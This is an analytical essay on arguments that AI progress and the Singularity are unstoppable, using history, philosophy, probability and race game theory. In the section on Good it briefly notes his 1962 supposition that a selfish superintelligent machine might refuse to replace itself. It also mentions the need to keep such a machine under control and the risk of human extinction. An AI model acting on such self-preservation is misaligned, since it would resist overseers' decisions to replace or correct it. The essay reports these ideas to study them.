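# The argument that technological progress and the Singularity cannot be stopped

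## What it means to say that a technology cannot be stopped

Some writers on technology hold that progress, above all in computing and artificial intelligence, will keep accelerating and that no person, company or government can stop it. In the best-known version, this acceleration leads to the Singularity, a predicted period when greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast for people to follow or foresee. The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the same idea in several books. According to a profile of him, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), his next book would call the quickening pace of change "unstoppable".

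People who run AI companies have since taken up the claim from futurists. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the coming future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". They find much the same outlook in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind.

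### The Singularity and the shape of the curve

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a value grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. Vinge and Kurzweil both borrowed the word, but with slightly different meanings. Vinge was concerned with superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. He thought that without it, accelerating progress would produce only a "glut of technical riches". He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had proposed in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would improve in a runaway sequence, an "intelligence explosion".

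In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claims that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage builds the tools for the next. He describes the Singularity as change so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He also concedes that there is no rupture in the mathematical sense, since growth rates stay finite and the curve only looks vertical to people living at today's pace.

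That concession follows from the kind of growth he has in mind. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each unit of time, such as a doubling every two years. In double exponential growth, the rate rises exponentially, so the doubling times keep shrinking. Kurzweil's main example is price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. By his figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Neither kind of growth reaches infinity in a finite time. A true mathematical singularity requires faster growth. For instance, a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its own square follows a curve like 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the finite time T.

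Most things that grow in the physical world do neither. They follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit, as bacteria do when they run out of food in a dish. The awkward fact for forecasters is that the early part of an S-curve is very nearly an exponential. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and beside it an S-curve that starts at almost the same place but has a ceiling of 1,024. (The formulas are 2^t for the first and 1,024 × 2^t / (1,024 + 2^t) for the second, with t in years.)

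| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 205 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 993 |

In year 5 the S-curve is 3% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 8 the gap is 20%, which is noticeable in clean data but easy to explain away in messy data. In year 10, its midpoint, the S-curve has reached half its ceiling and half the exponential's value. On the logarithmic charts that Kurzweil favors, that factor of two looks like a one-year delay. By year 15 the exponential is 33 times higher than the S-curve.

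A record of steady doubling is much better evidence about the past than about whether growth has a ceiling or where that ceiling is. Fisher and Severini trace a long dispute over this between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the leveling off will take. People who expect a ceiling can also misjudge where it is. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population, but the American figure is now about 92%.

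### Three arguments for the same conclusion

People who say that progress cannot be halted give three main reasons, and they often run them together.

The trend argument is that a long-run trend has continued through every past war, slump and change of method, so the next attempt to interrupt it will also fail.

The competition argument is that a rival who continues developing a technology will overtake any company or state that stops, so stopping changes only who develops it first.

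According to the replaceability argument, if one inventor does not make a discovery, another soon will, so restraint by any single person or laboratory delays the discovery briefly at most.

The trend argument usually rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. The competition argument doesn't need that view, because it assumes only that people fear rivals and want profit or power. Writers switch between the two. Fisher and Severini complain that Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a built-in property of technology and elsewhere explains it by demand, production costs and the incentives of executives. Only the second explanation gives governments a way to influence that growth, at least in principle, by changing incentives.

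### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Some people who expect superintelligence are careful to call it "likely" rather than "inevitable". In work from 2009 that Fisher and Severini discuss, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said the transformation of humanity depended on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both were probable but neither was guaranteed. Kurzweil goes further and holds that the exponential trend makes the Singularity "not just likely but inevitable", in the words of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

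But inevitable in what sense? There are at least three, and they call for different evidence.

To say that a technology cannot be stopped may mean that it will arrive whatever anyone does, just as the sun will eventually burn out whatever policies people adopt. Applied to human affairs, this is fatalism, which holds that trying to change the outcome is pointless. Such a claim is false if even one course of action would prevent the outcome, even if nobody will ever take it.

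An outcome may also be coming because people will choose it. Most of what Kurzweil wrote in 2001 about the forces driving technology is a claim of this kind. He expected machine intelligence to arrive through millions of small advances, each of which pays for itself, and he drew on his own experience of selling speech-recognition software. Each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the current price, his company could not give away the one before that, and some competitors that fell behind went out of business. He concluded that "we would have to repeal capitalism" to stop the process. That would be a very large change, but it is a way to stop it. His argument is a prediction about what buyers and sellers will prefer, and it would fail if their preferences or the prices they face changed enough.

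In the third sense, a technology cannot be stopped when many people would like to stop but cannot coordinate. Fishing crews can empty a sea that every one of them would rather preserve, because a crew that holds back leaves its share to the others. Vinge made a similar claim about AI when he wrote that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear of it", because competition would defeat any prohibition. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, saw the same obstacle but took it as a reason to start working on an agreement early. In an essay for Wired (2000), he wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species, what we wanted", and he warned that an arms race, once begun, is very hard to end. A working agreement with a way to verify compliance would refute this third kind of claim.

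Only the first of these is fatalism, since the other two are predictions about what people will do. Those predictions may well be correct, but even a correct prediction that nobody will stop a technology leaves open whether people could stop it if they tried. Critics who call inevitability claims fatalistic and defenders who call them realistic are often using "inevitable" in different senses.

### The idle argument

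Philosophers worked through the reasoning from inevitability to inaction more than two thousand years ago. They called it the idle argument, or the lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero, in *On Fate*, gives it in terms of a sick person wondering whether to send for a doctor:

1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover with or without a doctor.
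2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will fail to recover with or without a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument can be made without fate. Cicero notes that if "fate has settled that you will recover" is replaced with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover", the conclusion seems to follow just as before. That version requires only that every statement, including one about the future, is either true or false.

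Aristotle is usually read as avoiding the conclusion by holding that statements about events that are still open are neither true nor false. On this view, it is neither true nor false today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, could not make this exception because he believed that every statement is true or false and that fate governs every event. He therefore accepted the third step in full and objected instead to the words "with or without a doctor".

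Some outcomes, he said, are simple, meaning that they will occur whatever a person does, as death eventually will for any mortal. Others are complex, because they depend on the action that brings them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it does not follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it would be silly to add that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In such cases the outcome and the action are "co-fated" (the English translation of Cicero has "condestinate"). A patient who is going to recover may do so because a doctor comes, and then the first step of the argument is false. Tim O'Keefe's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the sentence "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true even of someone whose recovery the whole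 previous history of the world has determined.

Cicero's example of a simple outcome, the death of Socrates on a particular day, is a poor one. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, objects that the day depended on what Socrates did. This mistake is easy to make. Socrates was certain to die, which can make the date and manner of his death seem certain too, though they were not certain in the same way.

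Hugh Rice, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002), judges that the reply "seems exactly right" as an answer to the idle argument, though he allows that fatalism may cause other problems for deliberation. The ancient skeptic Carneades objected that if a chain of earlier causes fixes everything, then nothing is in our power, even if our actions are links in the chain. That is a fair complaint about free will, but it does not support the idle argument's conclusion that the doctor makes no difference.

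The same argument can be made with superintelligence in place of recovery and a treaty in place of the doctor. If superintelligence is coming, it will come with or without a treaty; if it is not, a treaty is superfluous; so there is no point in negotiating one. This version has the same flaw, because superintelligence is a very clear case of a complex outcome. Just as Milo cannot wrestle without an opponent, superintelligence cannot arrive unless somebody designs the chips, pays for the electricity and trains the model.

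Chrysippus's reply shows that an action can matter, but not that anyone will take it or that a particular treaty would be enough. It doesn't refute the competition argument, because defenders of that argument can agree that universal restraint would work and still deny that it will happen.

In an intermediate position, the outcome is fixed but people can influence how it comes about. Ancient writers illustrated this with a dog tied to a moving cart, which ends up in the same place whether it trots along or is dragged, though O'Keefe doubts that Chrysippus meant the comparison this way. Vinge comes close to this position. He argues that nobody can prevent the Singularity, but he is not a fatalist about how it will go. He adds that "we are the initiators" and compares the event to an avalanche, which small things set off and an early nudge might steer.

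Optimists can fall for a gentler form of the idle argument, like a patient who neglects the doctor because he expects to get well. In his Wired essay, Joy recalled reading Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, a book about building things atom by atom. It persuaded him that enormous progress was possible and "perhaps inevitable", which gave him "a sense of calm". He felt that if abundance was on its way, he need not stay up all night solving problems in the present. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed by how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers.

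### Coming and good

Joy had absorbed technological utopianism from Drexler, the belief that technology will bring about an ideal or nearly ideal society. Unlike determinism, which is a belief about causes, utopianism is a belief about value. Altman's "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable" express both beliefs, but neither implies the other. Fisher and Severini treat the question of whether AI will transform society as prior to the question of whether the transformation will help or harm, and they remark that public debate tends to skip to the second. The main figures combine answers to these questions in different ways.

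| Who | Is it coming? | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes; only an end to economic competition would stop it | Yes on balance, though with "many grave new dangers" |
| Vinge | Yes, if it is technically possible at all | Possibly "pretty bad"; human extinction is one outcome he names |
| Joy | Not necessarily; people can still change course | No; the risks are too great |
| Today's advocates of a ban on superintelligence | Only if governments let companies build it | No, or not until someone can show that it is safe |

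People tend to forget Vinge's position. He thought the Singularity could not be prevented, and it frightened him, so people who call a technology inevitable are not always trying to sell it. Joy and the advocates of a ban can accept the technical forecasts. Joy urged relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology or a field of research, because he took seriously the prospect of an intelligent robot by 2030.

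The distinction matters most for accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster because it is good, unstoppable or both. If development is good, that is a reason to speed it up, but the fact that it is unstoppable may not be. People do not usually try to bring forward a flood because they cannot prevent it. Arguing for faster development because it is unstoppable requires a further premise, usually that a worse rival will otherwise arrive first, and the strength of the case depends on that premise.

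## 1904 to 1965: early laws of acceleration, simultaneous invention and the intelligence explosion

The trend argument is older than computers. The American historian Henry Adams made a version of it in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. Fisher and Severini count him among the overlooked forerunners of the Singularity movement. Adams wanted a measure of progress that people already accepted, and he chose coal for the nineteenth century.

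Adams estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the increase came from better engines, which by his estimate had tripled or quadrupled the power obtained from each ton over those sixty years. Six doublings are a 64-fold increase, so the tonnage need only have grown 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years. As a check, he turned to ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower for a small sum, and Adams halved that figure for each decade back to 1835 to get 234 horsepower. He thought this accurate enough for his purposes, but it is a weak check because he did not give the power of any actual ship of 1835.

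Adams had no statistics for the years before 1820. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling every 25 or 50 years, adding that the exact period mattered little. Then, for convenience, he switched to a rule of squares, in which the force pulling the human mind forward in one century is the square of the force in the century before. "Any other formula would do as well," he wrote, suggesting chemical explosion and vegetable growth as alternatives. These are hardly interchangeable, because plants stop growing. Adams acknowledged this later in the chapter, writing that a mind that behaved like a vegetable "must reach its limits of growth".

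He stated his conclusion much more firmly than his evidence justified. The law of acceleration, he wrote, "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man", and resistance to it was "futile and fatal". He teased John Stuart Mill's generation for expecting growth to level off, and predicted that any American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. If the power in use had doubled every ten years, as he assumed, it would have grown about a thousandfold over the twentieth century, but the actual increase, though large, was far smaller.

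### The Rule of Phase

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams tried to calculate where the acceleration would end. He borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry, where a substance changes abruptly from ice to water to steam, and divided the history of thought into similar phases. A Religious Phase lasted until about 1600, followed by the Mechanical Phase of Galileo, Descartes and Newton. An Electric Phase and an Ethereal Phase (one of pure mathematics and metaphysics) were to come next.

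He first compared human thought to a comet falling toward the sun, but found that society had sped up much faster than any comet. The comet would also have implied that humanity had already rounded the sun and was slowing down. So he took a rule from electricity instead, and supposed that each phase lasts the square root of the one before. With a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the sums go like this:

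- The Religious Phase lasted 300² = 90,000 years.
- The Electric Phase lasts √300, or about 17 years (Adams says 17½), and ends in 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase lasts √17.5, or about 4 years, and ends in 1921.

Thought would then reach "the limit of its possibilities".

Adams recognized that others might choose a different closing date for the Mechanical Phase. If it ran to 2000, it would last 400 years, the next two phases would last 20 and about 4½ years, and the end would come in about 2025. He called the difference "negligible", which is true of the length of the last phase, but the end date moves by more than a century. He also thought a physicist might close the phase around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. The same arithmetic then puts the end in about 1890, nineteen years before he was writing. Changing the opening date has much less effect. A Mechanical Phase from 1500 to 1900 puts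 the end in 1924.

The rule adds about 20 years to whatever date the historian picks for the end of the last era. Adams's candidate dates produce answers from 1890 to 2025, which makes it less striking that one of them falls close to the recent boom in AI.

A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams counted in years, but his theory doesn't require it. Here is the same 300-year phase in other units.

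| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | about 2205 |

The series has no end, though Adams stopped at the Ethereal Phase. After the 4-year phase, the next square roots are about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2. These approach 1 but never fall below it, so the rule predicts an endless run of phases, eventually each lasting little more than a year.

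The coal figures were at least measurements that later figures could contradict, but the phases have no measurement behind them. Adams told any physicist whose arrangement failed to fit the facts to "assign new values to his variables" and try again. With that much freedom, one can fit a curve to almost any history. Later forecasts that count turning points can be checked in the same two ways, by asking who chose the dividing dates and how much the result changes with different ones.

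### One invention, several inventors

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray. The legal fight lasted until 1879 and cost millions of dollars, according to Brian Potter, in a passage reproduced by the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). If Bell had never been born, people would very probably have had telephones at about the same time.

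The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently at roughly the same time. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railroad. "Given the railroad and electric motors," they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

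They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor, though nobody can know in advance which inventions are coming. This view drew on Ogburn's broader theory of culture, which the psychologist Floyd Allport examined in *Social Change* (1924). Because human skeletons have barely changed since before the last ice age while culture has changed enormously, Ogburn inferred that culture does not depend on biology and follows its own laws. This is close to technological determinism, but the skeletons support only the claim about biology, since money, war, law or fashion could still drive invention.

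The sociologist Robert Merton extended the list to 261 cases in 1961. According to (Roughly) Daily, he observed that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered more than once. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber had published on it in 1917. Merton also argued that many discoveries made by one person would have been made by several if the first publication had not led everyone else to drop the work.

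Merton states the theory more carefully than most retellings do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he writes that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The attention matters as much as the tools. Potter's example is the maser, the forerunner of the laser. According to (Roughly) Daily, its scientific and technical ingredients had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Attention depends partly on salaries, grants, prestige and law, all of which governments can change.

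### The inventions nobody makes

A list of duplicate inventions contains only inventions that somebody made. The historian of science Derek Price, and later the psychologist Dean Simonton, asked how many duplicates chance would produce even if no invention were inevitable.

Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples attract several hands, and others attract none. If the average number of successful attempts per invention is μ, and the attempts are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly k people make a given invention:

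P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, the chance that nobody makes a given invention is e^(−1), or about 37%. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Out of 1,000 possible inventions, about 368 would never be made, and about 264 would have two or more inventors, almost exactly as many as Merton listed.

| Average successful attempts (μ) | Nobody makes it | One person does | Two or more do | Duplicated share of inventions actually made |
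|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

A list of striking cases cannot show what share of discoveries have duplicates, which is the figure that matters. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but the answers about current work imply a risk of only about 2.5% per project. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publication, found independent duplicates for 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first amounted to about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

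Taken literally, a duplicate rate of 2.5% matches the top row of the table, where 95% of possible inventions never appear. In a related calculation, Clancy finds that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2% to 3% a year, an idea that its author abandons has a 54% to 67% chance of still being unpublished after twenty years.

Clancy treats this estimate as only suggestive. As Merton pointed out, researchers stop trying to make a discovery once they hear that someone else has made it, which prevents some duplicates. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be important, and much rarer for the rest.

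Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, cites a count of 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but he concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history. Periods when rival blocs stopped sharing research come closest to that test, and in them separate communities with similar tools did not simply reproduce each other's results. Clancy describes how the topics of scientific papers on the two sides of the First World War drifted further apart each year the fighting cut off communication. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

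The model also shows why the loss of one inventor differs from a restriction on all of them. Take an invention with an average of three successful attempts. If one researcher among hundreds quits, the chance of the invention barely changes. If a law stops nine attempts in ten, the average falls to 0.3, and the chance that nobody makes the invention rises from 5% to 74%. With an average of 50 attempts, the same law leaves five, and the invention almost certainly appears anyway. The replaceability argument is therefore strong against a lone conscientious scientist, but its strength against a general restriction depends on how many independent groups are trying and how many of them the restriction reaches. This distinction matters for later uses of the evidence, including the 2025 argument by the start-up Mechanize that simultaneous discovery shows automation to be inevitable.

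### Von Neumann on prohibition

The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the computer and a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered a general restriction on technology in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). Unlike most of the prominent Americans whom Fortune magazine had asked to imagine the country in 1980, he was not cheerful.

He thought the world was running out of room. Human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly let people operate over larger areas, and that expansion had absorbed the strains it caused. But nuclear weapons could already reach across the whole earth, and he expected deliberate control of the climate within a few decades, so expansion could no longer absorb the strains.

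Banning the most dangerous technologies was, he said, a "pseudosolution", and he gave four reasons:

1. The sciences are so intertwined that in the long run only an end to all technological progress would work.
2. Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy had tried to draw such a line, and it held for perhaps five years at a time.
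3. A ban would have to be permanent and worldwide, because the military value of the forbidden techniques would reward whoever broke it. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts.
4. Prohibition ran against "the whole ethos of the industrial age".

The third reason is the competition argument, which von Neumann made nearly forty years before Vinge's paper. It is the strongest of the four, but it assumes that a ban needs the same policing everywhere, when a technology that requires rare materials or enormous plants leaves far fewer places to watch. The fourth is a judgment about what people will want, though von Neumann allowed that they might accept such a ban if the disasters they feared had already happened and had destroyed their faith in technological civilization, which two world wars had not done.

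He would have much preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the revulsion against it in 1945 would last any longer than that of 1918. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", new political institutions, and the qualities of "patience, flexibility, intelligence". "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, but he clearly believed that what people did from year to year would affect whether they survived it. He also warned that most first guesses about the political effects of technology turn out wrong. His technical guesses could be wrong too, since nobody today controls the climate on the scale he described.

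In *Defense in Atomic War*, an article from about the same time, von Neumann estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in a decade. He used this to illustrate how complicated weapons work had become, and made no prediction from it.

Von Neumann died in February 1957. The next year, in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of 25 years, recalled a private conversation between them. Von Neumann had said that ever-accelerating technology seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. This account relies on one friend's memory, and the sentence that Fisher and Severini quote gives no date or mechanism and does not mention intelligent machines.

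### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The key passage, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper reproduce in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, takes only three sentences. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
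2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument is weakest between its second step and its third. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual task, it can design better machines than people can. It does not follow that it can design a machine better than itself, still less that its successors can keep doing so. Suppose each generation improves on the last by half as much as the generation before it did. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If each gain is at least as large as the one before,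 the total grows without limit. Good's steps don't establish which of these would happen, because that depends on whether designing a better machine gets harder faster than the designers get smarter.

Good (1962) had himself noticed that a machine might not do everything it could. A selfish machine, he wrote, might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict.

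Even if every step of Good's argument holds, it only describes what would follow if somebody built the first ultraintelligent machine, and gives no reason to think that anybody must. Good separately thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built within the twentieth century, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI predictions, counts as a miss. He also believed that human survival depended on building it early, but someone who disagreed could accept the whole argument and still refuse to build the machine. Showing that the explosion cannot be stopped would also require an argument that somebody will always build the machine, which Vinge later tried to base on competition.

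## 1993: Vinge argues that competition rules out prevention

Good had explained what an ultraintelligent machine would lead to, and Vinge set out to show that somebody would build one. He first tried in an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Fisher and Severini call it the first published statement that the Singularity was inevitable. Vinge wrote that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was also "not important", but it is hard to know that nobody can interrupt a process without knowing what the process is. Ten years later he addressed this gap with an argument about competition.

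### The argument in steps

Vinge never numbered his premises. As he presents the case in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of his NASA paper, it comes to this:

1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades and will go on improving.
2. There are four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers may reach it by themselves, large networks may reach it together with their users, people may work so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists may improve the human brain.
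3. If such intelligence is possible at all, at least one of these routes will work once the hardware is good enough.
4. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage.
5. The advantage is so compelling that forbidding the advance only ensures that "someone else will get them first".
6. So progress would continue even if every government feared where it was heading.
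7. So if the Singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge counts the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, but the four routes can't fail independently. He says that the first three depend on better hardware, and in a later annotated edition he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. Anything that held back hardware, whether a physical limit or legislation, would therefore hold back all four.

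Vinge took the physical possibility seriously. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants largely agreed that a mind could exist in a machine, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in 10 to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

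If hardware performance doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1,000 in about 20 years and ten billion in about 66. The gloomiest estimate would therefore, by itself, only postpone the Singularity to the late 2050s. But Vinge thought that if the estimate was right, engineers would also be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required, and the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He wrote that people would probably see the result as a golden age, but that it would also be "an end of progress".

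In that exception, nature stops the Singularity. Vinge describes no case in which people stop it, and says only that they have the freedom "to establish initial conditions". He proposes doing this through intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable instead of building minds from scratch. He suggests letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing decision-support software that users can guide as well as consult. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer, but admits that he cannot show it is. He also worries that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

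Vinge's own premises may not leave room for such nudges. If competition is strong enough to defeat a ban, it should also defeat any gentler choice that puts the chooser at a disadvantage. Only nudges that benefit those who adopt them would survive, and some of Vinge's meet that condition. He remarks that portable access to computers fits so well with known economic advantages that plenty of people were already working on it.

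### Two games with different answers

The argument depends almost entirely on step 5. If a single country bans a technology, "someone else" is another country, but if every government wants to stop, it has to be a government that cheats or a group that no government can find. Whether governments would cheat depends on what they expect to gain, which can be analyzed with game theory.

Suppose two rival powers, A and B, can each either race to build a superintelligence or stop. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters for now. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

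| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If government B stops, government A gets 5 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument holds in it. Trust does not help, because a government certain that its rival has stopped would still prefer to race.

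But the payoffs in the table leave out the risk from the superintelligence itself. If any superintelligence, whoever builds it, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both sides at −10, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. The other cells change in the same way, except the one where neither side builds a superintelligence.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
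| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

Now A prefers to stop if B stops (3 against 2) and to race if B races (−1.2 against −2). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody runs off after a hare. It has two stable outcomes: both sides stop or both race. In either case, neither side gains by changing course alone.

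Which outcome occurs depends on whether each side believes the other will stop. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to stop. A needs less trust in B when the machine is more dangerous. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, A would have to be 77% sure that B would stop, and at a 50% risk only 8% sure. If the risk is below about 13%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

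If racing against each other makes both sides careless and raises the risk from 20% to 30%, A should stop even if B continues. Racing against B is then worth −2.3 to A, which is worse than the −2 A gets by dropping out.

This is awkward for Vinge, who supposes in step 6 that every government is afraid. Frightened governments are the most likely to be playing the second game, where a mutual halt can hold. His argument requires governments that are terrified of the outcome but still value winning as if it were safe.

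A defender of Vinge could reply that rivals may not fear the risk equally. If A puts the risk at 20% but B puts it at 5%, B expects 4.25 from racing alone and will race even if A stops. A knows this and races too, so one confident rival is enough to restart the race. The number of rivals also matters. If A faces ten rivals and each independently has a 95% chance of stopping, the chance that they all stop is 60%. With twenty rivals it falls to 36%, below the 44% that A required when B was its only rival.

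I think most readers of Vinge would say the best reply is in his phrase "every advance in automation". Companies and armies repeatedly choose whether to adopt the next slightly better system, which is useful and not very dangerous, rather than choosing once between superintelligence and a halt. Each of those choices may be a prisoner's dilemma even if the last one is a stag hunt. If so, a halt would have to begin while the systems were still mostly profitable, or wait for a final step that everyone recognized in time.

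Inspections can change the payoffs, though. If each side in the first table can inspect the other and will resume racing when it catches the other cheating, a side caught cheating ends up with 1 instead of 5. The expected payoff from cheating is then lower than the 3 from mutual restraint whenever the chance of detection is above one half. Verification can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, and the practical dispute becomes how reliably inspectors can detect cheating.

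Vinge also wrote that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, but that much of this deadliness may be unnecessary in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. If losing is tolerable, the side that is behind has less reason to race recklessly, though the side that is ahead is still just as tempted to finish.

### Racing without a brake

The best-known formal model of an AI race does not give competitors the option of stopping. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety competitors would give up to finish first.

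In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

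The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the reasoning is short. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

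s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of succeeding itself, compared with 50% if both had taken full precautions. The teams therefore face a kind of prisoner's dilemma over safety, although the model doesn't let them leave the race.

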